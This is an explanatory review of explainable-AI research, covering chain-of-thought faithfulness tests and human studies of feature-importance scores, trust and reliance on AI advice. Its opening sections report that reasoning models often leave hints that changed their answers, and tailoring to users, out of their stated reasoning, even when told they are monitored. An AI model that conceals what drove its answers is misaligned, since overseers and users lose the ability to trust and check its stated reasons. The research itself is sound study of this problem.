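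Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change that altered the decision and leaves out one that did not. In a typical experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

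Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords, such as "professor", and three other models judged the unclear cases. Six of the models show the range, in rounded figures:

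| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to keywords and other judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

The gap for Qwen3.5-27B shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition of acknowledgement. A chain of thought that mentions a professor's opinion passes the keyword search even if it presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The rate also depends on how the hints are worded. Young reports that in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which may partly explain the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1.

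Based on Claude Sonnet 4's classifications, the models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those that gave a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Users who can't see the chain of thought learn even less, since a rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so short replies without reasons were to be expected, although Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement.

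Newer models have the same problem in a more realistic setting. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. One question was about a local vote on resettling refugees, and the prompt also revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. This information was either stated outright or left for the model to infer, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool, such as an email search.

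Gema and colleagues examined answers that took the user's side and checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor them. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the preference came from a tool and when the model had to infer it. The difference in rates between preferences given in the user's message and those from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance, although the researchers reduced this risk by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without seeing the preference.

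A chain of thought that omits an influence may still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many steps, each of which still contributes to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a hint the model mentions may not have led to its answer, because the model may mention it only while checking an answer it reached without it. Tests with hints can show that an account is incomplete, but a chain of thought that passes them may still omit an influence that nobody tested.

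Stated reasons are most useful when someone can check them against the model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own decision changed. Larger models succeeded more often. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasons but changed the decision less often, so its explanations were more plausible but less faithful.

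*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to predict whether their answer would change if part of the input were missing, and what the new answer would be. This brings stated reasons closer to importance scores, because deleting the text shows whether the prediction was right. The lender can check its letter the same way, by deleting sentences 2 and 3 from the input and running the model again. If the model still refuses the loan, the refusal did not depend on the missed payments, even though the letter gave them as the reason.

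## What people learn about a model from importance scores

The lender can check a stated reason by editing the applicant's file and running the model again. Most people who receive an explanation can't do that, so what they learn about the model depends on how they interpret the explanation. Researchers usually measure this with forward simulation, in which people study some of a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for new cases.

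Suppose a trainee loan officer has studied several applicants to the invented lender, and a researcher asks the officer to predict the model's decision on a new one, who has a stable job, high debt and no recent arrears. The correct prediction is approval, because the formula gives 80, even if the officer thinks the loan is unwise. The researcher could also ask the officer to describe the lender's rule in words, pick out decisions the model got wrong, or rate their own understanding. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, none of which captures it completely.

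These tests can give different results for the same person. An officer who believes that the lender approves everyone with a stable job will be right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant, without knowing that debt and arrears matter. Another officer may know the formula but make mistakes in applying it. Spotting errors also takes knowledge of borrowers, because someone can predict an approval correctly but not know whether the applicant will repay. Self-ratings record how clear the model seems to a person, who may find it less clear when they have to use it.

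### Highlights that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues tested how faithful an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was actually no AI; a program drew each random curve of 200 points and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The peak or valley covered 30 points at a random position and was hard to find by eye because the rest of the curve had bumps of similar size. A coloured highlight, designed to look like a feature attribution, marked the region that determined the class. Participants had no prior knowledge to rely on, and the researchers knew the true explanation because they had written the rule.

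The researchers gave one group highlights that matched the true region. For the other groups, they shifted the highlights sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped with it. Participants made 20 training predictions, with feedback after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The highlights stayed visible during the test but didn't reveal the answer, because they showed where the peak or valley was, but not which of the two it was.

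| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. Reducing overlap from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop in performance of 10 percentage points. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with a drop of almost 15 points or with none. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

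With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants (45%) got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer highlights therefore mainly reduced how many people worked out what to do.

Some people who predicted accurately couldn't describe the pattern correctly. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the full-overlap group, 12 correctly mentioned peaks and valleys, nine described a wrong pattern, and two reported no pattern. The 11 who didn't describe it correctly may have learned to associate a shape with a class without being able to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. In the 85% group, 17 people described the right rule, but only eight of them reached 80% accuracy. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlights and not the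 curve underneath, for instance by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

Every group saw highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the poor highlights were merely useless or drew attention to the wrong place. Real methods may also fail in ways that a sideways shift doesn't imitate.

### Where to look and what to look for

Earlier researchers had compared explanation methods and found no sign that the more faithful ones taught people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran online experiments with 1,150 participants, who learned to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Participants studied five images at a time with the model's predictions and, in most groups, maps highlighting important regions. After each batch, they predicted the model's output for seven new images. The researchers hid the maps during this test because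 a map could give away the model's answer without teaching anyone how the model works.

The maps helped in two of three tasks. One classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background. Some people studied maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions of an image. After the third batch, they predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Several methods also helped people learn how a model distinguished two families of leaves. In the third task, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the examples. None of the six methods helped people predict its output.

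Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness with a deletion test. The scores did not predict which methods helped people, and the relationship may have been slightly negative. The researchers favour the explanation that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model responded to their shape, length or colour. Consistent with this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

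The methods also differed in how complicated their maps looked, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of faithfulness, which Baer and colleagues later did. The two results are compatible because a large loss of faithfulness can prevent learning, while small differences between methods may matter less than whether a reader can interpret the highlighted region.

Image tests can also make explanations look more helpful than they are, since a person who recognises the object in a photograph can often guess the model's answer. In a guess-the-class test with 43 participants, *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports accuracies from 81.6% to 91.7%, depending on the explanation method. Grad-CAM had the highest accuracy and the paper's own method had 89.7%, but in a side-by-side comparison participants chose the explanations from the paper's method as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials.

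### How people turn scores into a prediction

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal how people use the scores. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some sessions used signed scores, drawn as bars that pointed towards one class or the other. Others used unsigned scores, which showed how strongly features supported the model's output but not which output that was. The researchers identified four strategies, which a loan officer might use as follows:

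| Strategy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | picks a few features that usually seem to matter and ignores the rest | "People with stable jobs usually get the loan." |
| Prominent features | looks at the features with the highest scores in this case and recalls cases with similar values | "Debt and arrears matter most here, and the last applicant with both was refused." |
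| Adding up | gives each feature a direction and weighs the scores against one another | "The job counts in favour, but debt and arrears outweigh it." |
| Score patterns | compares the scores and ignores the feature values | "When debt scores higher than the job, it's a refusal." |

The last strategy is unsound because a feature's score depends on its value. Without scores, participants relied on fixed features. With unsigned scores, they used the other three strategies, and some became confused and went back to ignoring the scores. With signed scores, everyone added up the bars, often looking only at the longest ones.

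Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. The results therefore describe people who could already read it. Participants predicted what a model would output about a person's income, the type of forest in an area, or the quality of a wine. They practised on ten cases per session and took tests both with and without the scores.

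| Participants' accuracy | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned scores visible in the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed scores visible in the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Trained with unsigned scores, hidden in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Trained with signed scores, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

Showing the direction made a large difference for forests and wine. For income, the 5.7-point advantage over unsigned scores was not statistically significant.

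The forest results also show that people can score high in forward simulation without learning much about the model. People who could see signed scores were right 94.7% of the time, but when the scores were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen any, because they had learned to read the answer from the bars. Similarly, someone who knows that the average loan score is 47.5 can add +18.75, −5 and −11.25 to get the refused applicant's score of 50 without knowing anything about the lender's formula.

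Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that some learning lasted after the scores were removed. Their detailed comparisons support this only weakly, because of the six groups tested without scores, only the one trained on wine with unsigned scores did significantly better than people who had never seen scores. But the experiment may have missed real gains, because the researchers assigned only about one in seven participants to the group that never saw scores and split that group among three tasks.

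CoAX is also a cognitive model, a program that simulates the participants' reasoning. It stores past cases in a memory that fades over time, retrieves the ones most similar to a new case, and applies one of the four strategies. The researchers fitted the model to each person's answers and then used it to simulate new participants. The average accuracies of the simulated and real groups matched closely, with a correlation of 0.988.

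Matching individual answers is harder. The paper's likelihood figures imply that CoAX typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 63% without scores, 68% with unsigned scores and 73% with signed scores. The best of three standard machine-learning models gave about 56%, 55% and 65%, and guessing at random would give 50%. But CoAX has more adjustable parameters, and two of the standard models did better for signed scores on a measure that penalises this. The researchers also evaluated the fit on the same answers they had used to choose each person's strategy. This is good evidence that the strategies can describe what people did, but weaker evidence that CoAX could predict a new person's answers.

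The fitted model suggests that signed scores help because people don't have to remember which way each feature pushed the prediction. When people were shown unsigned scores, adding them up was the most accurate strategy, but only 37–39% of sessions matched it. Another 22–35% matched the strategy that ignores the scores.

### Feeling that one understands

People are often poor judges of what they have learned. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of participants with fully correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those with 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55% overlap, although these two groups predicted barely better than chance. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlights were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question) and mostly hardly at all otherwise. Even with fully correct highlights, the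 correlation appeared only among people who predicted well, so the ratings gave little indication of who had failed to learn.

Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate one's grasp of a complex system the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it among non-technical people who used SHAP explanations, with 40 participants in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants became less confident in their understanding when the researchers tested it. A few test questions may therefore help researchers and also show readers of explanations what they have missed.

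People can also underestimate how much an explanation helps them understand a model. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found an explanation of a transparent algorithm easier to understand than Shapley values, but scored higher on tests of understanding with the Shapley values. They also overestimated how well Shapley values would help them act on a decision or generalise to other cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a case where explaining a model's inner workings improved people's test results without significantly changing how well they felt they understood.

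People's satisfaction with an explanation is no better a guide to what they have learned about the model. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. One group read explanations that named a single cause, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". Another read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. The first group was right 61.4% of the time and the second 63.6%. The difference was not significant, but people found the counterfactuals considerably more satisfying. A group that received no explanation was right 59.0% of the time.

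### Whether the features mean anything to the reader

Warren and colleagues also found that people predicted more accurately from features with two categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than from body weight or the duration of drinking. A score can't help much if the reader doesn't know what the feature is or what counts as a high value. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but they can only guess how the lender measured character.

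*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire to measure how well people understand a model's features. The researchers developed and checked it with ratings from 1,440 people. Some items ask whether people know what a feature represents and can tell a high value from a low one. Others ask whether the feature is important for the outcome, should be used to predict it, and influences it fairly. The second set mixes understanding with approval, because someone who knows exactly what a postcode is but objects to its use in mortgage decisions would give it a low rating on those items.

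Features with familiar names can still be hard to understand. In a pilot with 54 respondents, Rossberg and colleagues found that the hardest feature in a medical dataset was "hearing (left)", perhaps because people didn't know how it was measured. Explanations can also be unclear because programs often split a category such as contract length into several yes/no features. A reader may then learn that a customer does not have a one-year contract, but not which contract they do have.

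In a larger study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing clearer features improves explanations. They trained two models on each of two datasets, one about phone customers and one about smoking. One model used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that people found easiest to understand from a slightly longer list of informative features. For smoking, the second model used age and weight in place of two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, barely changed, going from 75.35% to 75.25% for phone customers and from 75.40% to 75.54% for smoking.

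The researchers turned SHAP values from each model into short texts and asked 60 people which of two texts they understood better. They estimate that a typical participant would choose the text with clearer features 64.5% of the time for texts about phone customers and 71.6% for texts about smoking. Another 59 people rated the texts one at a time, and the differences in their ratings were small and not significant. Neither group had to use what they had read, so the study measured only how well people felt they understood the texts. The method also requires changing the model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

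### What the reader has to supply

To use the refused applicant's importance scores, a loan officer has to know what each feature means, including whether "debt" stands for having debt or for having little of it. The officer must also know that a negative importance score means the feature pushed the loan score down. An unsigned display would not show this direction.

An officer who knows all this could still make a mistake by adding up the scores, as the participants in *CoAX* did. The total is +2.5, so the officer may conclude that the lender approved the loan, but the scores are measured from the population average, not the approval threshold. The sign of the total reliably predicts the decision only if a total of zero coincides with the threshold, so the officer needs to know both the reference point and the threshold. Cases near a threshold also seem to be hard in practice. *Predictability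 and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for cases close to the model's decision boundary, and participants said they needed an explanation of the values themselves.

A well-labelled display can supply the meanings, directions, reference and threshold, but how features combine is harder to convey. Adding the scores gives the right total for this applicant but doesn't show that arrears affect the prediction only for people with stable jobs. Participants who tried the visual tool in *XALIGN* (2026) reported that they could see which features were important but found it harder to tell why the model had made a prediction, partly because of interactions between features.

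Contrasting cases may help here. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* found that people predicted a model's behaviour significantly better after seeing explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactual cases, especially with LIME. For the loan model, it would be enough to show the officer how clearing the arrears affects the prediction for one applicant with a stable job and for one without.

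## Effects on decisions and on trust

Forward simulation tests whether a person can predict a model's output. A trainee loan officer who can predict the lender's model still has to learn when to follow it. Many people hope importance scores will help by showing whether a prediction rests on good reasons.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as the officer's belief that the model gives good advice, while reliance is the act of following that advice. An officer may distrust a model and still follow its advice because there is no time to check it. Reliance is appropriate if the officer follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

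More trust can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applications, and 70 of its recommendations are right. A recommendation is right if it is to approve an applicant who would repay or to refuse one who would not. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
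|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious officer | 56 | 9 | 77 |
| Trusting officer | 63 | 24 | 69 |
| Officer who always follows the model | 70 | 30 | 70 |

If an explanation turned the cautious officer into the trusting one, the officer would follow the model 87 times instead of 65 and make eight more mistakes. With a model that was right 95 times out of 100, the same change would raise correct decisions from about 80 to about 87. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad, because it may only have made them follow a good model more often.

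*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's advice and could then change their decision. The experiments used three ways of classifying the results, which the review calls the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The table covers cases where the first decision and the advice differ.

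| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
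| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |

The traditional view compares only the advice with the final decision. An officer who agrees with correct advice therefore counts as relying on it appropriately, even if they had already reached the same answer and ignored the model. The appropriateness view excludes such cases and produces two rates: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right resist wrong advice. The dominance view is based on whether the technology's influence made the decision better or worse, so it can classify over-reliance as "beneficial".

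Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view and two used the dominance view, so "over-reliance" may mean different things in different papers. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### Two early studies

"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, provides the best-known evidence that importance scores improve judgement. It describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

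They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
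|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' trust in the classifier fell, which was appropriate because the classifier was bad. But no comparison group judged it a second time without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have preserved deserved trust. And the students were judging a whole model, whereas a loan officer judges one piece of advice at a time.

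Several experiments reported that explanations of an AI's predictions improved people's individual decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the AI alone would have been more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51% for people alone, 75% for people with the AI's help, and 87% for the AI alone. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have looked like a success.

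Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted influential words. For the test questions, the explanations were short written arguments that one of the researchers prepared because no program could produce reasonable ones.

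On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve the results. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate without help, 89% accurate with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% accurate when the AI also highlighted words that supported its recommendation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. They tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the overall effect was small.

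The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the words behind the AI's recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes on the reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. The harmful effect on the law questions came from written arguments rather than importance scores. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards. With a much stronger model, accepting advice uncritically would reduce accuracy less on these tasks, but people would have even less practice at catching its mistakes.

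### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research gives little reason to think that explanations have a large effect even on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2. This is weak by the scale they use, although their abstract calls it moderate, and it means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied considerably between studies, which implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting.

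The analysis doesn't cover the quality of decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a separate meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve them.

One possible reason is that a fixed display can't answer everybody's questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation would work better. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also consult SHAP scores, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, either on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots. The first chatbot offered a menu of questions, the second also referred to the features the participant had relied on, and the third used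 GPT-4 to answer freely worded questions.

| | Final decision agreed with the AI | Switched to right advice after a wrong first decision | Kept a right first decision against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot that used the participant's reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
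| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All the explanation groups agreed with the AI more often than the advice-only group did and were worse at resisting wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none matched the AI's 70%. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the advice-only group. Yet they gave up a correct decision most often, and the features they named as important matched the SHAP ranking less closely than those named by the other explanation groups. The experiment can't isolate the effect of importance scores because each interface combined SHAP with other methods.

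Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested SHAP separately. They divided 288 people into six groups that judged loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants decided eight more, and the AI's advice was right in five of them. Bars showing SHAP scores did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals didn't either by the study's strict threshold, although a later, unplanned analysis suggested that they helped people follow correct advice. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP bars.

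The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. High confidence roughly tripled the odds that participants would agree with the AI, even though its high-confidence advice was right in only two of four test cases and its low-confidence advice was right in three of four. Cau and Spano also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, not how well they think. Among people who saw explanations, high scorers were no more accurate than low scorers.

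Some people may not read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87% of those who received it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which may be why so few looked closely. Across the experiment, participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

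When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them. Coloured highlights had no significant effect on switching, while a bar chart or a written description of the same kind of scores made people more likely to switch. Among people without experience of AI, the written description led 77% to accept right corrections and 73% to accept wrong ones, so it was persuasive but hardly helped them tell the two apart. These comparisons are exploratory, and the highlights came from an earlier round with a simulated AI, so the format was not the only difference.

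Raising the stakes of a decision does not necessarily make people better at judging AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures. The disease was mild for one group, which was promised a £1.50 bonus, and life-threatening for the other, which stood to lose a £4.50 bonus. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer but followed wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate. Both groups reported the same median level of trust, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

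Johnson suggests that the participants found it hard to check their own judgements, and that pressure then led them to defer to the AI. They received advice without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether highlights would have helped. The two groups also rated the diagnosis as equally important, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake.

### Professional users

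Most of this evidence comes from people who don't make such decisions for a living. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Johnson explains that researchers often use novices because experiments with experts are expensive and hard to run on a large scale.

Professionals might use importance scores better, because an experienced loan officer knows which facts in a file are often wrong, and a radiologist can recognise that a highlighted patch on a scan is an artefact of the machine. But a plausible highlight may also reassure an expert who would otherwise have looked further. Technical expertise does not always prevent this. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to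 deploy them.

In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, cited by Atf and Lewis, argue that current explanation methods are "a false hope" for decisions about individual patients, but their argument is not an experiment on how doctors use highlights. In a clinical imaging study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, described by Spillner and colleagues, participants who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI. That study concerned the order of the steps, not feature highlights. Results from crowd workers are therefore a reason to test highlights with clinicians before relying on them, but they do not prove that clinicians would make the same mistakes.

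### When explanations help

Explanations have worked best for finding faults in a model as a whole. The 2016 LIME paper describes a test of two versions of the newsgroup classifier, the original and one trained after researchers removed many misleading words. The original was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw explanations were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages, whereas the usual method of comparing held-out accuracy would have favored the original.

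Other crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. They needed no knowledge of machine learning, and three rounds took about 11 minutes in total. Importance scores suit this task for two reasons. People could recognise an irrelevant word without knowing the correct label for any message, and a mistaken deletion did little harm because the researchers retrained the classifier and measured the result.

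Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only if it lets people verify the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues criticise this view. The view is appealing because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In Raees and Papangelis's example, a mistake in an email to one's boss could be embarrassing enough to make checking worthwhile, whereas people may accept a doubtful label for a tweet. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance by making the advice easier to check.

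The refused applicant's Shapley value of −11.25 for arrears points the officer to the payment record, where a phone call to the bank may reveal a clerical error. It doesn't help the officer check whether arrears should carry so much weight, because that would require data on many borrowers. Similarly, highlighted words in a review show where the AI found support for its answer, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to find out whether those words are typical of it.

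Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone verify the prediction. If a lender tells its officers that the model is often wrong about self-employed people, they know when to give more weight to other knowledge, even though the warning doesn't show whether a particular applicant will repay. Fok and Weld's condition is therefore too strict as a general rule, but it is still a sensible test of explanations meant to help people catch individual errors.

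Changing how people receive advice may help more than changing the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. They list second opinions and "cognitive forcing" as helpful. Cognitive forcing is interface design that makes people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the advice. But He and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues used that order in their experiments and still found substantial over-reliance.

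### The most an explanation can add

Guo and colleagues propose working out how much an explanation could possibly improve decisions before testing it on people. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome and always chooses the action with the best expected result. With information V, this person's average payoff is

R(V) = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]]

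Here s is the unknown state of the world, such as whether the applicant would repay, a is the action, and u is the payoff. The value of the information is R(V) minus the payoff from the best single action without it.

An explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information. If such explanations help real people, it is because people don't fully use the information they have. An explanation can therefore improve their decisions by at most the difference between their current performance and that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

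An invented example shows how to calculate this limit. A lender has 100 applicants, whose files record only whether they have a stable job and whether they have recent arrears. The payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The ideal officer approves a group of applicants with identical files only if most of them would repay, while a real officer looks only at the job.

| Group (25 applicants each) | Would repay | Correct decisions by the ideal officer | Correct decisions by the real officer |
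|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job, clean record | 23 | 23 (approves) | 23 (approves) |
| Stable job, recent arrears | 10 | 15 (refuses) | 10 (approves) |
| No stable job, clean record | 9 | 16 (refuses) | 16 (refuses) |
| No stable job, recent arrears | 3 | 22 (refuses) | 22 (refuses) |
| **Total** | **45** | **76** | **71** |

Without any information, the best policy is to refuse everyone, which is correct 55 times. With the file, an ideal officer would make 21 more correct decisions than that. The real officer already makes 16 more, so no explanation based on this file can add more than five. An importance score that drew the officer's attention to arrears might add all five. But if the officer responded by looking only at arrears and approving everyone with a clean record, the total would fall from 71 to 69, so the limit on how much an explanation can help does not also limit the harm it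 can do.

Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deciding whether to perform a biopsy. They set the payoff at 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that the patient's information is worth about 0.12 to an ideal decision-maker, roughly a quarter of the payoff without it. LIME and SHAP explanations alone provided much less of this value, and less than examples of similar or contrasting patients did. A program derived the human decisions from radiology reports, so the example shows how to calculate the potential benefit but doesn't show that any doctor would obtain it.

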